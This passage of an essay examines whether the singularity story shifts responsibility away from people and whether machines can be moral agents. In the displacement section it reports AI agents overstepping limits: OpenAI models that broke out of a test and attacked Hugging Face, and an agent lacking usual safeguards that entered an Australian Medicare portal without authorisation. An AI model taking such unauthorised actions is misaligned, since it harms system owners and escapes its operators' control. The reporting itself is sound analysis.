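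A company can easily manipulate this measure by raising a model's loss without making the model less useful. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Or suppose a model has a loss of 1 on ordinary text, but the company has kept it from learning to predict some unimportant 5% of the test, where its loss is 5. Its average loss is then 1.2, and its perplexity rises from 2.7 to 3.3, although it is no worse at anything that matters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, especially alongside other measures.

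Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which may be worse for safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that this kind of training reliably harms alignment. He adds that Kaplan's figures show alignment scores getting worse, though Kaplan calls them only suggestive evidence. If this is right, companies can make a model more intelligent while making its values worse, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

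Perplexity is also a strange way to measure how far machines exceed people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. By this measure, machines surpassed us years ago, when they could hardly do anyone's job. Perplexity can show that one model is better than another, but not when a model becomes too much for people to control. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That seems a better test, but it requires someone to judge how well people understand the machines, which perplexity doesn't measure.

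## Whether the singularity story takes responsibility away from people

Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits assumes that people can still decide how far machines will surpass them. Critics of the singularity story think it leads people to forget this, or helps companies hide who is deciding. They make four charges, which they often run together:

1. Inevitability: if superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, nobody chose it and nobody has to answer for it.
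2. Distraction: people who worry about future machines neglect the harm that present ones do.
3. Displacement: when something goes wrong, people blame "the AI" instead of the company that built and ran it.
4. Power: those who prophesy the danger claim the right to manage it.

These charges need different evidence. A company could accept the blame for every accident and still tell everyone that superintelligence is inevitable. The charges of displacement and power can both be true of the same company, although they seem to conflict because a company that claims the right to manage a danger is asking for responsibility. It could claim that authority before an accident and deny blame afterwards.

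### Inevitability

In 1983 Vinge was already sure that the singularity would come, though he thought nobody could yet predict how. He later argued that competition makes it unavoidable. Fisher and Severini call this argument the "competition explosion" and think Chalmers should have listed it alongside the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion.

Kurzweil relies less on competition. He traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny". In 2021, Altman called the future "unstoppable". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman discusses costs and incentives but, in Fisher and Severini's reading, ends up treating technology as an enormous force with its own fate. Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman all come close to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt.

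Competition consists of choices, so it can't show that nobody has a choice. Suppose two companies each think it would be best if neither built superintelligence, and worst if only the other did. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Company builds | −2 | −6 |

If the company thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, it expects −10*p* from holding back and −2 − 4*p* from building. Building is better whenever *p* is above 1/3. If both companies put the probability at 1/2, both build, and each ends up with −6. If both put it at 1/5, neither builds. The companies want the same things in both cases, and only their beliefs about each other differ.

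Fisher and Severini similarly write that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, writes that the prediction also attracts investors and researchers and makes governments reluctant to regulate. He thinks that when technology executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us".

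Expert surveys can strengthen the belief in the same circular way. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used them to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. Attendees of such conferences are more likely than other researchers to expect human-level AI.

Companies may not be able to escape the race just by changing their minds. In the example, each company needs a good reason to think the other will hold back, which in practice probably means inspections. And a company that wants superintelligence for its own sake will build it regardless of what it believes about its rivals.

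Even an inevitable outcome would not excuse the people who bring it about. If six soldiers in a firing squad shoot an innocent prisoner, each can say the prisoner would have died anyway, but all six are still to blame. Inevitability also wouldn't settle when superintelligence arrives, who owns it or how carefully they have tested it.

People have sometimes declined to build things they probably could have built. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. This is a weak precedent, because a cloned person would give no country or company much of an advantage.

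### The comparison with religion

Some critics explain the sense of inevitability by comparing the singularity to religious prophecy. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has developed the comparison most fully. He calls the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI" and argues that they borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. His examples include Revelation, 1 Corinthians, and 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, two Jewish works written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise the argument, which comes down to these parallels:

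| | Apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What divides the world | Good and evil | Mind and body, machine and biology |
| What is wrong with it | The wicked rule and the faithful suffer | Minds learn slowly and die with their bodies |
| What will replace it | A new world made by God | A universe full of computation |
| Who will live there | The saved, in new and incorruptible bodies | AIs, and people who have uploaded their minds |

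Both stories can also have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first produces a paradise on Earth, and then machine life replaces biological life.

Geraci's evidence comes mostly from a close reading of popular books, though he also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers. The parallels are strong for Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise immortality. They are much weaker for Good, whose argument includes neither uploaded minds nor a guaranteed paradise. Some of the parallels also appear elsewhere. People who campaign for a vaccine, for example, think that something is badly wrong now and that a better world is coming. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld also noted that what these writers promise conflicts with most Christian ideas of transcendence.

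Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the comparison more bluntly in *Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He said that belief in a superintelligent AI "is a form of religion" (quoted in Bjarnason, 2023). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) collects some of his other names for it, including "Religion 2.0" and "string theory for computer programmers". He thought it appealed to atheists because they don't have to believe in God at the outset and only have to imagine building something just like a god.

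Cegłowski distinguished arguments about a belief's content from arguments about the kind of people who hold it and what it does to them. He thought the case for superintelligence was weak on its content, but also that people could be suspicious of it without refuting it, as they would be of a stranger in robes who offered them eternal life.

The comparison bears on inevitability because prophecies usually come with a guarantee. In Revelation, God ensures that the end will come, so believers can prepare for it but can't prevent it. Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, bases his guarantee on the law of accelerating returns.

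People can believe that the ending is fixed and still work hard. The symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, at the former home of the Panacea Society, a religious community founded in 1919. Its members were sure that Christ would return, and they campaigned for the bishops of England to come and open a sealed box of prophecies. But they worked only on what the prophecy required of them. Similarly, someone certain that superintelligence is coming may work hard to make it safe without ever asking whether to build it.

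This criticism fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom, who was Cegłowski's main target. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is likely only if present trends continue and the technology proves feasible, and he doesn't think the outcome is fixed. Unlike the God of Revelation, a superintelligence would be built by engineers, and people who fear it can ask those engineers to stop.

Resemblance to religion does not make a prediction false. Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) opens with an example. In 1945, before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The idea was as apocalyptic as anything in Revelation, but the physicists at Los Alamos didn't dismiss it for that reason. They did the calculations and concluded that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski points out that they could trust this answer because they understood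 nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands AI that well, so the fear of it is harder to confirm or dismiss.

However, the resemblance may explain why people believe the prediction on weak evidence. The promise of living forever is attractive whether or not Kurzweil is right, so suppose a reader has a 60% chance of being convinced if he is right and a 50% chance if he is wrong. Each convinced reader should then raise our estimate of the odds that Kurzweil is right by a factor of only 1.2, or less if the readers influence one another.

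One former believer describes this attraction in an essay excerpted by the Oxford Martin School. She grew up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture. Later she carried a book of these promises everywhere in her backpack, like "a secret gospel", and she now finds it strange that she wasn't more sceptical. One case doesn't show that this is common, and people can also have bad reasons for disbelief, such as not wanting to sound like a member of a sect. The comparison with religion is therefore a reason to give little weight to how many people believe in the singularity or how fervently, but not to ignore measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measurements didn't exist in 2016, when Cegłowski called the subject "completely inaccessible to experiment".

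### Distraction

Cegłowski also thought the belief did harm. According to a synopsis of his talk reproduced by Boucher, fantasies of superintelligence keep people from solving problems in this life "by convincing us to focus on the life to come".

The philosopher Luciano Floridi develops this charge in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). He says he once found belief in the singularity funny but now thinks it "irresponsibly distracting". He calls it a rich-world preoccupation, and thinks it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios when 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lack safely managed sanitation.

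Floridi's argument depends partly on the claim that superintelligence is far too implausible to worry about. He compares it to Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove the teapot, but that is no reason to believe in it. He thought that smart technologies had as much intelligence as an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros together still gives zero. This view was defensible in 2022, but it is hard to defend now that AI systems prove famous conjectures and do a growing share of AI research. If there is a real chance of superintelligence in the coming decades, thinking about it is no more a distraction than thinking about an asteroid that might hit the Earth.

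His other main thesis has lasted better. He argues that engineers have separated agency from intelligence, so machines can act successfully without being intelligent at all. If he is right, people need to worry about what machines do, whether or not they ever become superintelligent.

A plausible danger can still take attention away from others. O'Sullivan's examples of neglected harms include software that tracks warehouse workers' every movement and the trauma content moderators suffer from material they view to train AI systems. He argues that governments have concentrated on hypothetical future systems instead. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models.

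This evidence is fairly weak. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost eleven months before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also cites the European Union's AI Act, but he admits that it tries to regulate present harms and only "devotes a section" to the risks of more powerful models. To show that one concern has displaced another, he would need evidence that governments would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

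Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. People who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about the immediate harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about those harms than about the end of humanity.

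This is good evidence that people can worry about both. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, not how people divide limited time and money. A doctoral student who spends five years on how to control superintelligent machines can't spend the same years on biased hiring software. O'Sullivan says that money and prestige draw young researchers to superintelligence. This is plausible, though some of them might otherwise have worked in advertising rather than on problems like biased hiring software.

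Hope for superintelligence can distract people as much as fear of it. Horgan's *The Singularity Cult* describes a clip in which Altman says that once we have a really powerful superintelligence, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult." Even if that is true, it gives people little reason to postpone cutting emissions, because superintelligence may arrive late, not at all, or in a form that nobody can safely use. A politician who wants to postpone the cuts could still easily quote the remark.

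### Displacement

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, has argued for years that talk of intelligent machines hides the people behind them. In *The First Church of Robotics*, a 2010 New York Times article, he wrote that the idea of artificial intelligence lets people avoid accountability by pretending that machines are taking on human responsibilities. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 New Yorker article, he suggested treating AI as a tool, and language models as a way of combining the work of the many people who wrote the models' training text.

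Headlines about AI accidents often present the AI as acting alone, which is the framing that worries Lanier. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, the Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* gave Australian journalists expert comments on the attack. "By itself" is true in that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but people had built them, chosen the test and decided how to contain them.

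In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) describes the same event as something the company did. In his account, OpenAI took a fairly common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many agents into "poorly fenced digital wilds" because it badly wanted to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

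Newport blames the company, but he thinks belief in superintelligence helps to explain what it did, because people who are convinced that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He is concerned that the belief makes people careless before an accident, whereas Lanier is concerned with the excuses they make afterwards. Newport's evidence about motives is thin, since he relies on conversations with people connected to the companies. He also admits that OpenAI may have wanted a good result before selling shares to the public, so a company that cared only about money might have run the same test.

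He also says nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines. Even if he is wrong about that, he may be right that the test was reckless. If superintelligence is close, carelessness with less capable agents is even more worrying.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how responsibility might be shifted away from people, and how that can fail. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

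| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |
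| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI built and deployed the agent. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the company's research team had been using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. Information Age reported that this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

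OpenAI was also responsible for supervising the agent, but it apparently noticed nothing at the time. Its staff found the breach later, when they reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, called it the latest incident that the company had not known about for months. No human could watch billions of runs, but OpenAI decided to run that many, so the number doesn't excuse the lack of supervision.

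OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after its own security team had recorded it. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it first.

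OpenAI's descriptions changed as the criticism grew. In its September email, the company began by stating that "an OpenAI model" had found a way in, and it offered to brief the agency. When the news broke, the company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and had notified officials after discovering the activity, as Compton (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*. That was true, but the company left out the four weeks between the discovery and the notification.

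On 28 September OpenAI took more of the blame. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote "We are sorry" and said that "our models" had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. But it also called the breach a new kind of incident and "an emerging global challenge", as though it were something that happens to AI companies in general. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman was absent.

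Albanese often talked as if the agent were a person, but he did not excuse OpenAI. He said the agent had "infiltrated" a website and "didn't accept no for an answer", and one journalist asked him whether the AI had started this itself or whether a foreign state or somebody else was behind it. He telephoned Altman to complain about the delay and the way OpenAI had reported the breach, and set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", because the data were aggregated statistics, but called the delay utterly unacceptable.

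So people can say that a machine acted and still hold its maker to account. Lanier's fear did not come true in this case, at least politically. Legal responsibility may be harder to establish, because many computer crimes require that somebody meant to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to. A company could be plainly at fault without having committed such a crime. Whether these cases leave a real gap in responsibility is partly a philosophical question about what machines are.

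A government can reduce the problem by giving companies duties that don't depend on what anyone intended. In November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a rule requiring AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A reporting rule would deal with the delay, which ministers criticised most, but would not by itself address the earlier and arguably more important decision to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the live internet.

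### Power

O'Sullivan's main charge is that the people most vocal in predicting superintelligence are the ones building it. He argues that by warning of a catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role they can use to justify enormous investment, little regulation and leaving decisions to a few people.

There is some evidence that warnings from developers carry special authority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Fisher and Severini note that within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed new steps towards governing AI worldwide. He said the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and treated the statement as the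 view of experts in general, although experts disagreed deeply.

But Guterres responded by proposing more control over the developers. If executives issue warnings to avoid regulation, they risk bringing on more of it. O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 also only partly fits his charge. The company's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with capital. If so, executives like Altman get their power mainly from money, staff and computers, and they might have nearly as much power if they had never mentioned superintelligence.

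His remedies include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. Many people who fear superintelligence want the same things. They disagree with him about which danger matters most, but they may agree that companies shouldn't be left to manage it.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a broader version of the charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

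- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading minds through space
- rationalism, meaning the online community around Yudkowsky
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future

Gebru and Torres argue that so many companies treat artificial general intelligence as an unquestioned goal because of these movements, and that the movements' ideals come from early twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while harming marginalised groups and concentrating power.

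The link to eugenics is real but limited. Julian Huxley, who popularised "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But eugenics was once so common among educated people that The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) calls the association "too pervasive to function as a simple taint". The essay finds a closer link in secular religion, because Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics", hoped it would become a religious tenet of the future.

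The ideas grouped under the acronym are also only loosely connected. The science writer Adam Becker, a strong critic of these ideas, calls the ideology "sprawling and ill defined", according to Lawfare. Its members constantly argue with one another. Yudkowsky, for instance, wants companies to stop building the superintelligence that Kurzweil looks forward to. If the acronym covers both of them, applying it to someone doesn't explain why that person wants to build superintelligence.

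Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because testing requires knowing what the system should and shouldn't do. The Medicare breach supports this, since few people would think to test whether an agent would break into a government website when asked about medical spending. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks. Opponents of superintelligence recommend something similar for quite different reasons.

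### Scepticism and self-interest

Companies can benefit from doubt about superintelligence as well as from warnings about it. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argued this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He compared AI with tobacco, industrial chemicals and fossil fuels, where companies paid to spread doubt about the dangers of their products in order to delay regulation. AI companies could have the same motive, and spreading doubt would probably be easy because the subject is so uncertain and there are already plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. Baum thought most scepticism in 2018 was honest, and he presented its use by companies as a possibility, not something that had already happened.

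In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made nearly the same charge as O'Sullivan had, describing some of those who warn about AI as "self-interested opportunists". Fisher and Severini quote his explanation that chief executives stand to make more money if regulation protects them from new competitors. But Andreessen uses the charge to argue against regulation, and he has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in AI.

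Neither side can win the argument by pointing to the other's motives. A company that sells fire extinguishers profits from warnings about fire, but the danger of fire is still real. If both warnings and denials can be profitable, the public has to judge the arguments themselves and ask whether the speaker accepts any outside control.

By that standard, many of the people who took the danger most seriously do fairly well. They may be wrong about the danger, but they still treat people as responsible for it. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be under the control of the United Nations, and Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath. Even Floridi, who thinks singularitarians are irrational, says one of their dogmas is that the present generation has a primary responsibility to prevent the singularity or make it benign.

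Public warnings also make it harder for a company to plead ignorance. Liability for negligence usually depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a company that has published long reports on how its models might cause a disaster can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen one.

In November 2026 campaigners used Anthropic's warnings about AI against the company. The head of Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety. The center now organised a new one that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central accusation, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. By November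 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Anthropic could defend its position as consistent by appealing to the argument from pre-emption. But that argument depends on the outcome being inevitable, and a leading company in the race helps to make it inevitable.

The statement has no legal force, and its signatories don't agree on what to do next. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some are accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and may only want Anthropic to stop making its warnings, while others are safety researchers who presumably want the company to act on them.

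## What moral agency is and whether a machine can have it

Australian ministers blamed OpenAI, not its agent, for the Medicare breach. That seems right, but philosophers disagree about why. Perhaps today's agents lack something that later ones could have, or perhaps no machine could ever deserve blame.

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls such a being "a genuine source of moral action". Other philosophers use the term for anything that we expect to meet moral standards or that handles moral matters competently. A machine might meet the last definition but not the first if it handled moral matters competently but didn't deserve blame for its mistakes.

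Suppose a hospital network lets a program decide who receives each donated kidney. The program scores patients by how well the kidney matches them, how long they have waited and how many years of life they would probably gain. It assigns a kidney to a 30-year-old man. Ruth, who is 61 and has waited six years, dies a month later.

The program helped cause Ruth's death, but that doesn't make it a moral agent. A faulty refrigerator that spoiled the kidney would have caused a death too. Following a moral rule, such as preferring whoever has waited longer when patients are otherwise equal, isn't enough either. The ticket machine at a cheese counter follows much the same rule, but fairness isn't its reason for doing so.

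A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can be responsible for anything. Ruth was both an agent and a patient. A baby who needs a kidney is only a patient, because a baby can't be responsible for wronging anyone. The question of whether the program wronged Ruth is separate from whether anyone could wrong the program, for example by deleting it.

### Agency without a mind

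James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted ethical machines into four grades in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Grade | What it takes | Moor's example | The kidney program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Any version |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in safeguards | A cash machine that checks the balance before paying out | A version that rejects incompatible blood types |
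| Explicit ethical agent | It applies ethical principles to varied cases and resolves conflicts between them | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | A version that weighs Ruth's long wait against the younger man's extra years |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness and free will | A normal adult human | None that anyone knows of |

Moor thought engineers should aim for explicit ethical agents, which in 2009 existed only in fiction. He proposed testing them by asking them to justify their decisions. If a robot could do this as persuasively as a good human judge, that would be evidence of its competence in that area.

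Language models make this test look too easy. A model can write a persuasive case for giving the kidney to the younger man, and probably an equally persuasive one for giving it to Ruth. The reasons it gives after a decision may also have little to do with how it made the decision. A good justification therefore shows that a system can handle moral reasons, but not that it acted on them. If an explicit agent chose badly, Moor would call it "causally responsible" and have somebody repair it rather than blame it.

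Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who separates agency from intelligence, had already proposed a more generous test with the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They require three things of an agent:

- interactivity: it changes its state in response to its surroundings
- autonomy: it can also change its state without any outside stimulus
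- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes

The kidney program is interactive if it re-ranks patients when a new one joins the list. It is autonomous if it also updates the ranking by itself overnight, and adaptable if it learns from past transplants how much weight to give each factor. Whether it has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which features an observer chooses to consider. A doctor who sees only the rankings sees a program that changes its own rules, but an engineer who reads the learning code might see one fixed procedure that turns data into weights. At the engineer's level, the program isn't adaptable.

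Morality then works as a threshold on whatever the observer measures. The hospitals might require that nobody with a suitable match waits more than eight years. The program is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

This would be a practical way to monitor software. But a program that made one mistake in 10,000 allocations would count as evil, just like a surgeon who sold kidneys to the highest bidder. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate morality from responsibility, so calling the program evil doesn't mean blaming it. Their disagreement with stricter philosophers is therefore partly about what words mean. They describe something that can do good or evil, and they leave open who, if anyone, is responsible for what it does.

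### Consciousness, understanding and free choice

The standard view is much stricter. Himma says in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent must be able to choose its actions freely and must know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, it must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. He thinks all this requires consciousness, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

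Himma gives the example of a man whom someone else has injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage. The man doesn't freely choose what he does next, because the drug directly causes it. If the kidney program learned its own weights from thousands of transplants, it is not much like the drugged man, even though programmers made it. People didn't choose their genes or their upbringing either, so if being shaped by others ruled out free choice, nobody would have any.

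Semler accepts demanding conditions for moral agency but denies that any of them requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to have an experience. A moral agent needs to act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. Intentional action depends on beliefs, desires and intentions, and people often have these without feeling anything. Someone may pack a passport because they believe that Switzerland is a country, but there is no particular feeling of believing it.

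Understanding is harder. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities it involves, which include following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Suppose the kidney program can explain why it would be wrong to rank patients by race. If it understands this, it should also conclude that ranking them by postcode is wrong in a city where postcode closely tracks race. Drawing that conclusion takes reasoning, and it isn't obvious why it would also take feeling.

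The philosopher Carissa Véliz replies that a moral agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler answers that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But we have at least suffered ourselves, and Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so his argument is partly speculative. The argument makes an unconscious moral agent seem possible but doesn't show that anyone has built one. Searle would add that no program understands the explanations it gives.

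If Semler is right, something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. It could wrong Ruth, though perhaps nobody could wrong it, because nothing would feel bad to it.

### Something to lose

An unconscious agent of this kind might know that it had done wrong and offer to compensate the victim. Joseph Sifakis, the computer scientist who proposed the replacement test for intelligence, thinks we still could not hold it responsible, because it would have nothing at stake. The argument in Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, goes roughly like this:

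1. People who break rules risk their reputation, their freedom and their quality of life.
2. Punishment therefore matters to them, which is part of why we can trust them and hold them to account.
3. People can give a machine a negative score, change its values, restrict it or disconnect it, but it doesn't suffer from any of this as a person would.
4. So punishing a machine can't mean what punishing a person means, and it makes little sense to hold the machine responsible.
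5. Responsibility must therefore stay with the people and organisations that design, deploy and operate it.

Sifakis leaves open the possibility that a machine could knowingly break a rule. He writes this as does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬may(*x*, *a*)), which means that agent *x* does *a* despite having a record that *a* is not allowed. A kidney program that moved a donor's friend up the list might fit this. But he says the formula describes only what the agent has on record and does not determine who should answer for the result.

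The idea that morality requires having something at stake is older. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that "only living things have needs and act on needs". On this view, things matter to an animal because it feels hunger and fear, and data alone can't make anything matter to a machine.

Companies are an awkward case for this argument. Sifakis assigns responsibility to organisations as well as individuals, but nobody can jail a company or make it feel pain. He could reply that a fine hurts the people who make up the company, since shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs. That is true, and no similar group of people makes up the kidney program. But making someone suffer is only one purpose of a sanction.

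| Purpose of the sanction | What it requires | A company | The kidney program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate Ruth's family | Property | Yes | Only if the law gives it some |
| Discourage future wrongs | Plans that take penalties into account | Yes | Only if it plans ahead |
| Prevent a repetition | Some way to change or stop the wrongdoer | Yes | Yes |
| Inflict deserved suffering | The ability to suffer | Only through its people | Probably not |

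Sanctions on a machine could serve some of their purposes even if it felt nothing. A program that planned ahead might allocate kidneys fairly to avoid losing control of their allocation. It wouldn't yet be acting for a moral reason, but the same is true of a company that obeys the law only to avoid fines.

People can be responsible even when punishment can't affect them. A man who commits murder knowing he will die that day has little to fear from a court, but he is still to blame because he understood what he was doing and chose to do it.

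The machines that Sifakis wants engineers to build would even have a kind of reputation to lose. He describes a factory robot that delivers packages to the wrong places after its sensors fail. The other machines and the human supervisors stop relying on it, so it sets itself the goal of regaining their trust, perhaps by offering to make test deliveries. Sifakis would presumably answer that the robot doesn't mind losing its reputation. But then his argument depends on the ability to suffer rather than on having something at stake, and he is close to Himma's view that only conscious beings can be responsible.

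The last step has a different problem. Even if the machine can't be responsible, it doesn't follow that some person is, because perhaps nobody is.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued that this would happen more and more often. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from a principle that most people accept:

1. People are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
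2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
3. They therefore lack enough control to be responsible for some of the things it does.
4. Society is unlikely to give up such machines.
5. So there will be more and more harmful machine actions for which nobody can justly take the blame.

With ordinary tools, control passes from the maker to the user. If you burn your house down with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Matthias thinks learning machines fit neither case. He imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes her miss an important meeting. The lift did not malfunction, because errors are part of how a system that learns by trial and error works.

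The kidney program could produce a worse case. Suppose it learns that patients from Ruth's district tend to do badly after transplants, and starts ranking them lower. They do badly because the district's clinic is short of staff. No programmer wrote this rule and no doctor approved it, but if a person had made the same decision, we would call it unjust.

Critics reply that people don't need to predict exactly what a machine will do to be responsible for it. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't know whom it will bite, but is plainly to blame when it bites. Similarly, the hospitals knew that a learning program might pick up unfair patterns. They could have stopped it from learning while in use, compared its results across districts every month and let patients appeal. If they did none of this, they had control and failed to use it. Matthias partly anticipates this objection in a footnote,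 where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning.

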